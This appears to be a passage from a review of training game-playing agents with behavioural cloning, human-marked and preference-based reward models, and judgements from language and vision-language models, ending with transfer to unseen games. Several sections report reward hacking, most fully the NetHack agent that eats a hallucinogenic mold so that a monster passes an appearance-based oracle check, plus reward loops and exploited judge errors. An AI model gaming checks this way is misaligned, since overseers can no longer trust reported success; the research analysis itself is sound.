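Without the extra cloning step, the agent reached the right jumppad only about 40% of the time after the same day of training, even though the task looks like a mirror image of reaching the left one. The reward model did not cause this, since the best one ranked nearly all the held-out pairs correctly for this jumppad too.

The researchers found the cause when they mapped the routes the finetuned agent took before reinforcement learning. Its successful routes to the left jumppad began about equally often from all four starting points. Only 1% of its successful routes to the right jumppad began from the two starting points on the right, while 84% began from a single starting point on the left.

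As a rough calculation, suppose the agent reaches the right jumppad in 300 of 1,000 episodes, with about 500 episodes starting on each side. Then 297 of those successes begin on the left and three on the right, so the agent succeeds 59% of the time from the left and 0.6% from the right. At those rates, 21 updates would include about 100 successes from the left and one from the right. An agent that learned the route perfectly from the left but never from the right would succeed in 50% of all episodes, not far above the 40% the researchers observed.

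The scoring may have made the problem worse. Reaching the wrong jumppad ranks above reaching none, so it probably earned a middling score, and any positive score makes the actions in an episode more likely. Training may therefore have reinforced the wrong route from the right-hand starting points.

More comparisons would not have fixed this. They can show that the right jumppad is better, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the agent takes. The agent already reached the right jumppad fairly often, so a developer who looked only at the overall success rate would have no reason to expect trouble from half of the starting points.

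With the extra cloning step, the agent learned to reach the right jumppad almost every time within the same training budget. Why this worked is less clear, since under the assumption above, at most about three of the 200 imitated episodes began on the right. The cloning probably strengthened a general tendency to head for the right jumppad, which carried over to other starting points because the policy uses the same weights everywhere. Once this produced a few successes from the right-hand side, the agent could learn from them through reinforcement learning.

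### How cloning on selected recordings reduces variety

Jelley and colleagues tested this explanation by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained agent without first cloning the 300 selected recordings. This agent used more varied routes and learned to reach the left and right jumppads at more similar rates. But for both jumppads, its success rate started lower, rose more slowly and finished lower.

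Cloning on selected recordings therefore made success common enough to label and reinforce, but it also removed some of the routes that the agent needed later. The researchers balanced the 300 recordings by jumppad, but they don't mention balancing them by starting point. Developers could easily check for such gaps by counting successes separately for each starting situation before reinforcement learning.

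Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, give a more general account of this problem. They say that a pretrained policy π covers the demonstrator's actions if, in every state,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ge \gamma\,\pi_{\text{demo}}(a\mid s)$$

for some positive number γ. If γ is 0.01, the agent may need 100 times as many attempts as the demonstrator before it tries a particular action. They prove that ordinary cloning can fail to provide any such coverage when there are too few recordings, and that reinforcement learning may then be unable even to match the demonstrator.

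If a demonstrator takes an action 10% of the time in some situation, and the data contain five examples of that situation, there is a 59% chance that the action never appears. A policy that copies the recorded frequencies exactly would then give the action zero probability, so the agent would never try it during finetuning. Neural networks rarely output exactly zero, but in Bleeding Edge a success rate of around 0.6% seems to have been too low for a day of training to be enough.

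Wagenmaker and colleagues propose training the policy to reflect uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do. If there are four possible actions and every probability distribution over them seems equally likely beforehand, an action that doesn't appear in five examples still has an expected probability of 1/9. With many examples, the method is close to ordinary cloning. They report that it made reinforcement learning more effective on simulated and real robots without making the pretrained policy worse.

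Their method might keep an agent from committing too strongly to one jumppad, but more variation in single actions doesn't necessarily produce a successful ten-second route. They also note that in language models, a lower prediction error after pretraining can accompany worse results after finetuning, because the model has become overconfident. VPT's zero-shot play was also a poor predictor of its performance after finetuning.

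### People marking progress in the Playhouse

The Playhouse is a simulated 3D house full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, asks questions or gives instructions such as "Build tower with tissue rolls", and the other, the solver, responds. Abramson and colleagues pretrained a solver with 71 million weights by behavioural cloning on recordings of pairs of people.

They decided against asking people to compare two recordings. The solver might be building a tower in one and answering a question about the colour of a chest in the other, and it is hard to say which went better. Even interactions that begin the same way can soon diverge.

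People watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom counted as progress. Wandering into another room or knocking over other objects counted as a mistake. The researchers collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes. At five minutes each, that is about 30,000 hours of recordings, three times as much as the play used to pretrain the Bleeding Edge agent.

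Some of the marked recordings showed the agent playing alone, and others showed two people. In a third kind, a second person watched the agent, took control when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back. The reward model could therefore learn from successful behaviour that the agent did not produce by itself.

### How the marks became a reward

The reward model estimates a value U(t) for how well an episode has gone up to time t. Training compares two moments of the same episode. If people made only positive marks between an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the loss is

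$$-\log\sigma\big(U(t_2)-U(t_1)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to two moments instead of two clips. If there are only negative marks between the moments, U(t₁) and U(t₂) swap places. If there are no marks, a different term penalises any change in U. If there are both positive and negative marks, training ignores the pair.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in U. Suppose U rises from 1.0 to 1.8 when the agent picks up the duck. The agent's reward is 0.8, and the reward model's loss for that pair of moments is 0.37. If the agent then drops the duck and U returns to 1.0, its reward is −0.8. The rewards over a whole episode add up to the final U minus the initial U, so the agent gains almost nothing by repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it. This guards against the "reward pits" that trapped agents in Atari, but the protection depends on people marking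 the backward steps and on the reward model learning from those marks.

Like the Bleeding Edge reward model, this one started from the cloned agent's network. Jelley and colleagues kept the agent's part fixed, but Abramson and colleagues continued to train the whole network, including to imitate people. They also created artificial mistakes by pairing some recordings with the wrong instruction or replacing the solver's answers with unrelated ones. An alternative reward model that predicted the marks directly also produced a better agent than cloning alone, but it worked significantly less well than the model that compared moments.

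For reinforcement learning, the program recreated the house as it was at the start of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's instructions while the agent acted freely. No one had to be present during training, but a replayed setter can't respond if the agent asks which ball to move. The agent also kept training on the recordings of people, much as replayed cloning preserved skills in NetHack. The researchers needed a KL penalty only for the part of the policy that decides when to speak.

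### How people judged the finetuned agent

In live tests, people gave the agent instructions for five minutes and judged whether it carried out each one. The finetuned agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained only by cloning, and it finished faster. Abramson and colleagues report this success rate as 93% of the human rate in one part of their paper and 92% in another. On 162 scenarios from episodes in which people tried to challenge the agent, the finetuned agent also did better than a cloned agent with more than twice as many weights.

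An agent trained on human approval might only learn to look competent to people, so the researchers also used six tests with programmed success criteria that had not contributed to the agent's reward. Finetuning improved performance on all six. When the agent had to put one object next to another, further cloning no longer helped, but reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent improved more on physical tasks than on answering questions.

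The researchers trained another agent using the programmed criteria of these six tests as its reward. It did well on the tests but poorly when people gave it instructions in their own words. This supports using human feedback, but the programmed rewards covered only six kinds of task with fixed wording, while the human marks covered a much wider range of instructions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the variety of the training tasks rather than the source of the reward.

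The researchers also repeated the process on one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, had people mark them and trained a new agent. They then collected 66,000 episodes with the new agent and repeated the training. Each round improved the result, and the second agent scored higher than people did on this task.

Repeating the process matters because, as Abramson and colleagues explain, a reward model is "local", meaning it is useful only for judging behaviour similar to the current agent's. The frozen reward models in Atari had the same weakness.

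The marks could also make an agent short-sighted, because people find it easier to judge immediate progress than long-term consequences. Suppose the shelf is full, so the agent has to take something off before it can put the duck there. If people usually mark removing objects as a mistake, the agent may avoid this necessary step. Marking longer stretches of play could help, but people would then give much less feedback per episode.

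### Human and synthetic judgements compared

Bleeding Edge used as few as about 100 comparisons, while the Playhouse used 5.1 million marks. The Bleeding Edge reward model had to recognise one fixed goal, which the agent already achieved fairly often, whereas the Playhouse model had to judge almost any request a person might make in the house. The difference in the amount of feedback therefore doesn't show that comparisons are thousands of times more efficient than marks. Abramson and colleagues also say that it remains unclear how performance depends on the amount of data.

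The program that ranked the Bleeding Edge episodes made no mistakes, while contractors in the Atari experiments mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Jelley and colleagues expect feedback from real game designers to be noisier than theirs. They suggest asking people to rank five recordings at a time, which gives ten comparisons, and estimate that this would provide four times as much information per recording watched as comparing two at a time. The gain is actually a little under threefold, because the comparisons are not independent. Five recordings can be ordered in 120 ways, so a complete ranking contains 6.9 bits rather than ten.

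Perfect labels make the right-jumppad result easier to interpret because they rule out human error as the cause. But the labelling program could already detect which jumppad the agent had reached, so the researchers could have used that as the reward. The experiment therefore shows that preferences can convey a goal that a program can already check, but not that they can convey something harder to define, such as a style of play.

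The paper also doesn't compare its method with cloning the 100 selected recordings that led to the chosen jumppad. That baseline would have shown how much the preference comparisons and reinforcement learning added.

In December 2025, Jelley and colleagues revised the paper into a position paper arguing that agents in general should be trained like large language models, with the Bleeding Edge experiment as a proof of concept. The experiment shows how the training stages affect one another, but a ten-second task with synthetic preferences is a narrow basis for that conclusion. The Playhouse results better support using human feedback in open-ended tasks, though they required an amount of human time that few game developers could provide.

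### Preferences from human takeovers

*Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game* (2025) later returned to imitation in Bleeding Edge, training agents to reproduce a recorded route. It compared ways of processing the images, including a pretrained world model of the game.

Much of the recent work on finetuning pretrained policies with preferences is in robotics. *FDPP* (2025) uses human preferences to finetune policies that generate movements by removing noise, and lists longer tasks as future work. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) combines preference training for vision-language-action models with human help while the robot operates.

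*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) gets its comparisons from moments when a person takes control of the robot. It pairs the person's correction with the short sequence of actions the policy had predicted for the same situation, and trains the policy to have a lower imitation loss on the correction than on the rejected prediction. The policy also continues to train on its original demonstrations.

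Comparisons of this kind can favour behaviour that the agent doesn't yet produce. In Bleeding Edge, a designer could take the controller at the right-hand starting points and steer to the right jumppad a few times. Each correction would both demonstrate the missing route and mark it as preferred. If the designer only compared the agent's own attempts, both routes would usually lead to the wrong place.

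## Rewards taken from pretrained models instead of people

The Playhouse reward model needed 5.1 million human marks, far more than most developers could afford. A model pretrained on text or video can provide similar judgements at much lower cost. It can score how closely recent play matches a written task, pick the better of two moments or decide whether an attempt succeeded. In most of the experiments below, the pretrained model provided these judgements, and the agent trained with them had never played before.

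Such judgements are most useful when rewards are rare. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to open a locked door. When the agent first finds a key, it has no experience showing that keys are useful, and it is rewarded only if it happens to use the key on the door. A language model's training text connects keys with doors, so the model can rate picking up the key as progress. Human annotators can do this too, but a program can ask a model for hundreds of thousands of such judgements.

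### Matching gameplay to a written task

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, built a judge called MineCLIP from narrated Minecraft videos on YouTube. They trained it on 640,000 clips of 16 seconds, each paired with a transcript of what the player was saying. One network turns a clip into a list of numbers and another does the same for a sentence. Training makes the two lists more similar for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. In simplified form, the loss for a clip v and its transcript t is

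$$-\log\frac{e^{s(v,t)}}{\sum_j e^{s(v,t_j)}},$$

where s is the similarity and the sum runs over all transcripts in the batch, including the right one. If the right transcript scores 5 and two others score 3 each, the loss is 0.24. If all three score the same, it is 1.10.

During reinforcement learning, a pretrained network compares the agent's latest 16 frames with a task description, and their similarity is the reward. Developers don't have to write a new reward for each task, because the same network can score the frames against any sentence. But 16 frames last only 0.8 seconds at Minecraft's usual 20 frames a second, so the score may show that the agent is facing a sheep but not that it has been standing there for a minute.

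Fan and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks. The agents started with MineCLIP's image network but had no experience of playing the game. In eight tasks the game could check for success, and the agent received a reward for succeeding in addition to MineCLIP's score. The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | MineCLIP and success reward | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
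|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

MineCLIP averaged 37% and the hand-written reward averaged 45%. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written reward because a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but with only eight tasks and large differences between runs, the test could easily miss a real gap. MineCLIP's advantage over the success reward alone, which averaged 7%, is much clearer.

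The model that provides the rewards also needs training on the game. When the researchers used OpenAI's original CLIP without training it on their Minecraft videos, the agents failed every attempt at all eight tasks. The researchers suspect that CLIP's rewards were misleading, and worse than no extra reward, because Minecraft's animals look too different from real ones.

MineCLIP provided the only reward for the other four tasks (finding an ocean, finding a portal, digging a hole and laying carpet) and was also used to judge which attempts succeeded. The reported success rates of 33% to 98% therefore can't show whether the agents hacked the reward. MineCLIP's judgements matched people's almost perfectly on 200 recordings per task, but an agent trained to maximise its score may behave quite differently from what those recordings show.

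In one small experiment, Fan and colleagues finetuned an agent that had already learned all 12 tasks. Before finetuning, it succeeded at hunting pigs in 1.3% of attempts and at harvesting spider string in 1.6%. Finetuning with MineCLIP's reward raised these rates to 46.0% and 36.5%, using about 5% of the usual number of training samples. Agents trained from scratch for as long reached 0% and 12.5%. Both new tasks were similar to ones the agent already knew, hunting cows and fighting spiders.

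### A language model compares NetHack messages

Motif uses text instead of video. NetHack displays a message such as "The door opens." on 10% to 20% of its screens. Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from agents that had trained on the game's score and drew 500,000 pairs from them. They asked Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, which message in each pair was the better sign of progress. They had the model first write down information about NetHack and analyse both messages, and they allowed it to answer that neither was better. They fitted a reward model to its choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

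The agent started from random weights, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues finetuned cloned policies in the same game. The language model never chose a move, and the reward model stayed frozen while the agent trained.

Before using the reward r(m) for a message m, the researchers changed it to

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m)\ge\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

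where N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. The threshold ε is the median reward, so the less favoured half of messages earn nothing. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. However often the agent repeats it, the total stays below 1.21. This guards against the "reward pits" seen in Atari. Without the division, the agent got stuck in endless loops, seeking out objects that its controls did not allow it to use.

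An agent trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than one trained on the score. An agent trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, but they report that Motif sometimes doubled the score of the agents that had supplied the messages. A reward of 1 for every message, whatever its content, was not competitive, so the language model's choices mattered.

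Motif's advantage was largest in tasks where the game rarely gave rewards. In two tasks, the game gave a reward only when the agent reached the third or fourth dungeon level. Agents trained on that reward never succeeded, even with a standard novelty bonus, while agents trained with Motif made substantial progress without the game's reward.

The agent trained on the score hurried downstairs for quick points and met monsters it was too weak to fight. Motif's reward favoured opening doors, finding passages and killing monsters, and the agent trained on it survived longer. The agent trained on the score killed its own pet in 99.4% of games, because killing the pet earns points and stops the pet from taking the agent's kills. The agent trained on Motif's reward did so in only 33.4% of games, though this varied widely between runs.

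### Finding the oracle by hallucinating

In the hardest task, the agent earns a reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time with Motif's reward and the task reward combined, but it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to wait, often for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate. Hallucinating makes monsters look like other characters, so the agent approached a monster without attacking and tried to survive until the monster happened to look like the oracle. The success check relied on appearance, so it counted the task as complete.

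The hand-written success check was at fault, much like VPT's inventory check, which counted phantom items. Motif's reward contributed by teaching the agent to survive and fight well enough to reach the exploit, which an agent trained only on the task reward never found. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the combined rewards produced a strategy that neither produced alone.

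When the researchers changed the check so that a hallucinating agent could not succeed, Motif still found the real oracle, though less often. Under the original check, rewording the language model's prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning also changed the agent's strategy, and it went down the dungeon to look for the oracle. The rewording made no significant difference to the game score in a separate test, so a developer who compared prompts only by score would have missed the change in strategy.

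Prompting the language model to prefer combat increased kills by 150%, but the resulting reward model also favoured attacking the pet.

### How often vision-language models agree with people

Few games describe events in text as NetHack does, so newer judges are often vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *SIMA 2* (2025) uses one, Google's Gemini, to set practice tasks for an agent and score its attempts.

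*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of judgement on Minecraft recordings, and its 2025 version uses GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each task, then scored the play from one frame in every 30. On 236 pairs of recordings, its choices of the better one matched those of expert players with an average F1 score of 84.0 out of 100, which falls with both missed and mistaken choices. MineCLIP scored 34.6. GPT-4o scored 100 on survival and exploration but only 62 on crafting, where small details matter.

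The paper's headline figure of 91.5% averages six criteria, including efficiency and creativity, while the 84.0 is for task progress. The test also left out pairs the experts considered tied or equally bad. Such pairs are common when a task is too hard for the agents, as the many draws in BASALT showed.

*PlaySuite* (2026) compared how six people and a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rated progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. The model came within one level of a person's rating in 90.4% of comparisons, while people came that close to each other in 93.0%. This measure is lenient, since two raters picking levels at random would be within one level of each other 52% of the time. Two models from other developers agreed with people less often, at 77.3% and 81.2%.

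Agreement on recordings doesn't show that an agent can learn from the judgements. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, tested both agreement and learning. They had a vision-language model compare two screenshots and choose the one closer to the goal. They then fitted two reward models to its choices, one that scores a single screenshot and one that compares the current screenshot with an earlier one. The second model helps because scores for single screenshots can shift during training. In a toy task where the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring, only the second model worked, because no position was better than any other.

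The table gives percentages for four Minecraft tasks. The first column shows how often Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most consistent of ten models tested, chose the right screenshot. The other columns show how often agents succeeded after training on each reward.

| Task | Gemini's accuracy | VLM-AR3L | MineCLIP | Detailed hand-written reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 82 | 85 | 11 | 99 | 84 |
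| Milk a cow | 78 | 95 | 31 | 38 | 37 |
| Shear a sheep | 80 | 70 | 20 | 67 | 47 |
| Hunt a cow | 76 | 52 | 9 | 58 | 15 |

These figures suggest that an agent can learn from a judge that is wrong about a fifth of the time. But they are rough, because each comes from three training runs with only five test attempts at each run's best checkpoint. The large lead in milking cows may be due mostly to the weakness of the hand-written reward, which barely improved on the success reward. MineCLIP's 9% at hunting cows is far below the 83.5% that Fan and colleagues reported, which suggests that results with learned rewards depend heavily on the set-up.

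### Why false successes do the most harm

A model used as a judge can miss a success or reward a failure, and rewarding a failure is usually worse. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied similarity rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, in a grid world, and in a 2D game like Minecraft. Agents trained on these rewards often did worse than agents given only a bonus for novelty.

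The researchers altered recordings and instructions so that they no longer matched, for example by reversing the recording, cutting it short or adding "do not" to the instruction. The judges still gave the altered pairs high scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents exploited this by repeating the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected the moves that needed good timing.

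Huang and colleagues explain the difference by treating the judge's reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. With a single reward of 1 at the goal, a state T steps away has the value

$$V=\gamma^{T}.$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.90 when it is 10 steps away and 0.37 when it is 100 steps away. Suppose the judge rewards an agent for taking a key that the agent has only walked past. The agent appears to be 10 steps from the goal, but it has to go back for the key and is actually 100 steps away. Training then draws it towards a place that is worth much less than it seems. If the judge instead misses a real success, the agent loses some guidance but has no reason to prefer the wrong place. When the researchers simulated judges that made only one kind of mistake, false successes lowered the final score more than missed successes did.

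Newer judges have the same weakness. In *SWE-Game* (2026), which checks games written by coding agents, a vision-language model found about 75% of defects from video, while executable tests found 94%. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from a vision-language model rose throughout training on a robot assembly task, although the robot never completed the task. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video generator on a similar judge's verdicts about mazes, and the generator learned to show confident movement along plausible but wrong paths.

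Huang and colleagues reduced false successes with an all-or-nothing reward, and agents learned faster. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses another defence. It supplements the task reward with a reward for changes in the judge's score, much like the Playhouse reward. This defence would not have prevented the hallucination strategy in NetHack, because the flaw there was in the task reward.

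### What models change about labelling

People would need about 670 hours to make Motif's 500,000 comparisons at the rate of 750 answers an hour that Ibarz and colleagues estimated for Atari. Motif performed only slightly worse with about 100,000 comparisons, which would still take people 130 hours, but its performance collapsed with a few tens of thousands. The saving is smaller on video, but Zheng and colleagues still found GPT-4o 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than human judges for 30 Minecraft recordings.

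More comparisons also cover rare events better. If an event appears in one clip in 1,000, about 1,000 of 500,000 random pairs will have exactly one clip that shows it. That is roughly 90 times as many such pairs as in the human comparisons for one Atari game. But Motif's messages came from agents that had each trained for a billion steps, and the language model could not compare messages that never appeared during those agents' training.

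More labels can compensate for random mistakes but not for a consistent bias. If a judge picks the better of two events 80% of the time, a reward model trained on enough of its answers will still rank the events correctly. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to choose longer messages, and more labels from the same model would only reinforce that bias. People can share biases too, as the Atari contractors did when they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, but hiring different annotators or changing their instructions may reveal the problem.

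Using a pretrained model to label play also makes it practical to keep judging an agent's latest attempts, which Ibarz and colleagues found necessary to prevent persistent reward hacking. Chen and colleagues do this by drawing screenshots from the agent's recent experience. However, a model that mislabels a failure as a success will probably do so again. People could look for such errors by checking a small sample of the attempts that the model rates highest.

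## Agents adapted to games they were not pretrained on

Motif and MineCLIP each trained agents within one game. A game held out of pretraining is a harder test of what an agent has learned. In a zero-shot test, the pretrained agent plays the new game without further training, which shows how much of its skill carries over. In a finetuning test, the agent first trains on the new game, and researchers compare it with an agent that had the same training but no pretraining to measure how much pretraining helps an agent learn. VPT's results showed that success in one kind of test is weak evidence about the other.

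### Five held-out Atari games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained a single network on 41 Atari games and held out five: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and StarGunner. The training data were recordings of other agents learning each game from its score, so they ranged from beginner to expert play. They covered 4.1 billion steps, or nearly nine years of play.

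An agent that simply imitated these recordings would copy the bad play along with the good. The network therefore learns to predict the return still to come, as well as the next action and reward. When the agent plays, a program shifts the predicted returns upwards:

$$P(R\mid\text{expert})\propto P(R)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right).$$

Here κ is 10, and returns run from −20 to 100. Suppose the network gives an 80% chance to a return of 10 and a 20% chance to a return of 34. The formula multiplies the odds of the higher return by e², or 7.4, which raises its chance to 65%. The program draws a return from the new probabilities, and the agent chooses an action consistent with that return. With this method, the agent reached 126% of human performance on the training games, averaged over the middle half of its scores.

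For each held-out game, the researchers finetuned a copy of the network on 1% of the recordings. This was a million steps according to the paper's main text, but about 500,000 according to its appendix, which would be roughly nine hours of play. The agent did not play during training, and it never had to discover a reward because the recordings included skilled play. The researchers also used only games in which an ordinary learning agent clearly beats random play. These did not include Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye or Pitfall, where rewards are rare, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining on other games helps with games like these.

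The pretrained transformer did best on the held-out games, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. It is unclear how much of its lead came from pretraining, because Lee and colleagues did not train a transformer from scratch on the same 1%. The only agent they trained from scratch used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action from recordings. Pretraining improved CQL's results, but the transformer beat CQL both with and without pretraining. The transformer may simply learn better from small amounts of data.

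The researchers did not test whether the network could play a new game without finetuning.

### NitroGen and a matched comparison

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison with a much broader set of games. The NVIDIA-led team pretrained an agent by behavioural cloning, without any reward, on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games.

As with VPT, the researchers needed to know which buttons the players had pressed. They collected videos with a picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen, where each button lights up as the player presses it. A network read the actions from this picture. In tests on six games, it identified buttons correctly in 96% of frames and explained 84% of the variation in joystick position. The researchers covered the picture before training the agent, because the agent could otherwise have read the actions from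 it.

For the held-out test, they pretrained the agent on every game but one and finetuned it on recordings of the game left out. They compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and trained on the same recordings with the same amount of computing. They ran this test on two unnamed games. Pretraining raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in one, a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels and permanent death), and by 25% in the other, a 3D action role-playing game.

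These are relative gains. If the agent without pretraining completed 40% of its tasks, a 10% gain would bring this to 44%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 52%" comes from combat tasks in the action role-playing game, after finetuning on 30 hours of recordings. With the same recordings, the gain was 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks that depend on the game's own mechanics. Pretraining therefore seems to teach skills that many games share, such as dodging an attack or following a path, but little about rules specific to one game.

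The benchmark has three tasks per game, so if the researchers used the same tasks here, each category in the breakdown would be based on only about one task.

Magne and colleagues also tested NitroGen without finetuning on 30 tasks in ten games, with people judging whether it succeeded. It completed a fair share of them. The agent had trained on the full dataset, so this was not a test on held-out games, and the researchers say it may have seen parts of some fixed levels. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time, which suggests that it had not just memorised routes.

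### Playing a new game without training on it

SIMA 2, Lumine and Game-TARS all build on vision-language models, so they have knowledge from text and images as well as from gameplay. All three were tested zero-shot in new games.

Google DeepMind made SIMA 2 by finetuning Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of its general model, mostly on recordings of people playing. The recordings came from three research environments, including the Playhouse, and seven commercial games, such as Valheim and No Man's Sky. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning in the same environments, rewarding the agent when a program confirmed that it had completed a task or answered a question correctly. None of this training included the two held-out games, Minecraft and ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village.

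*SIMA 2* reports that the agent beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10% in both games. The figure is presumably in percentage points, because SIMA 1 could do very little in either game. Out of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 managed two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 managed 26.

DeepMind also recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts at a subset of the tasks, they succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. DeepMind concludes that the agent's zero-shot play is approaching that of a first-time player, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People mostly failed because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored poorly. People also learned a game's mechanics within two or three tasks, so they were not beginners for long.

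The comparison with SIMA 1 doesn't show what caused the improvement, because SIMA 2 has a different underlying model and different training. DeepMind also tested Gemini models without gameplay training. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, so general knowledge alone is not enough to operate a game. But those tests used the ten environments SIMA 2 was trained in. The same tests in ASKA and Minecraft would have shown how much the gameplay training contributed to zero-shot play.

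Lumine comes from ByteDance and had the narrowest gameplay training of the three. *Lumine* (2025) started from a vision-language model with 7 billion weights and trained it to imitate people playing one game, Genshin Impact. The training data consisted of 1,731 hours of ordinary play, 200 hours with written instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. The contractors who recorded it stayed in the first region of the game's world. Without further training, the agent completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours.

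This is a much longer stretch of play than the short tasks given to SIMA 2. It also shows that an agent doesn't need to train on many games to play another one. However, story missions in commercial games give players a lot of help. The researchers praise Genshin Impact for its clear on-screen tutorials and gradual increase in difficulty. An agent that can read benefits from these as much as a beginner does.

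*Game-TARS* (2025) describes ByteDance's other agent, which had broader training. Its pretraining data covered over 500 games and included more than 20,000 hours of gameplay, along with images, text and recordings of people and programs using computers. The unseen test environments were VizDoom (a research version of the shooter Doom), MiniWorld (a simple simulator of 3D rooms) and browser games from the website Poki.

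The researchers report that Game-TARS did nearly as well as people who were new to the browser games, and that it beat three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, in the shooter. Unlike ByteDance's agent, those models had not been trained specifically on gameplay. Given how badly Gemini did in DeepMind's tests without such training, beating them is a fairly low bar. The best-known result is a success rate in Minecraft about twice that of the previous best agent, but it isn't a held-out result, because the training data included a large amount of Minecraft.

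| Agent | Held-out games | Training on those games | Source of reward | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Five Atari games | 1% of the recordings | Game score in the recordings | Other pretraining methods; CQL from scratch |
| NitroGen | A roguelike and an action role-playing game | Recordings, 30 hours in one test | None | The same network from scratch |
| SIMA 2, zero-shot | ASKA, Minecraft | None | Programmed checks, in training games only | SIMA 1; first-time players |
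| SIMA 2, after practice | ASKA | Its own attempts | Gemini's scores | SIMA 2 before practice; experienced players |
| Lumine | Wuthering Waves, Honkai: Star Rail | None | None | Completion of story missions |
| Game-TARS | Poki games, VizDoom, MiniWorld | None | None | General models; people new to the browser games |

Only NitroGen's row compares an agent with an otherwise identical one that had no pretraining.

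### How new the games were

A game can be absent from the training data and still be familiar in many ways, most obviously in its controls. All 46 Atari games used the same 18 actions, which Lee and colleagues give as a reason to be cautious about their results. NitroGen always controls the same gamepad, with 16 buttons and two joysticks, and the other three agents use a keyboard and mouse. Developers also tend to use the same keys for the same actions, so an agent that has learned to walk forward with W in one 3D game can often do so in another.

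The held-out games also resemble the training games in genre. Lee and colleagues held out Space Invaders but trained on Demon Attack and Phoenix, in which the player also moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots upwards. ASKA is a Viking survival game like Valheim, one of SIMA 2's training games. Wuthering Waves is an open-world action role-playing game much like Genshin Impact, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from Genshin Impact's developer, although its turn-based combat is quite different.

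DeepMind acknowledges that ASKA and Minecraft share a lot with the training games, such as gathering resources, crafting and fighting, so it also tested SIMA 2 on The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool. With a person giving instructions, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It inferred how to use the tool from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen. The Gunk differs more from the training games than ASKA does, but DeepMind reports only a single demonstration and no success rate.

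NitroGen offers the best evidence that similarity to the pretraining games matters. Action role-playing games made up 35% of its training hours, more than any other genre, and Magne and colleagues suggest that this is why pretraining helped more in the action role-playing game than in the roguelike. But they compared only two games, and other differences between the two could also explain the result.

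Agents built on language models may have learned about a game from text even if they never trained on its gameplay. Minecraft is the clearest case, since there are so many guides to it online. SIMA 1 had no such source, which DeepMind suspects is one reason it did poorly in Minecraft, along with the game's blocky appearance. SIMA 2's Minecraft score therefore tests whether the agent can turn Gemini's knowledge into key presses, but not whether it can learn unfamiliar rules.

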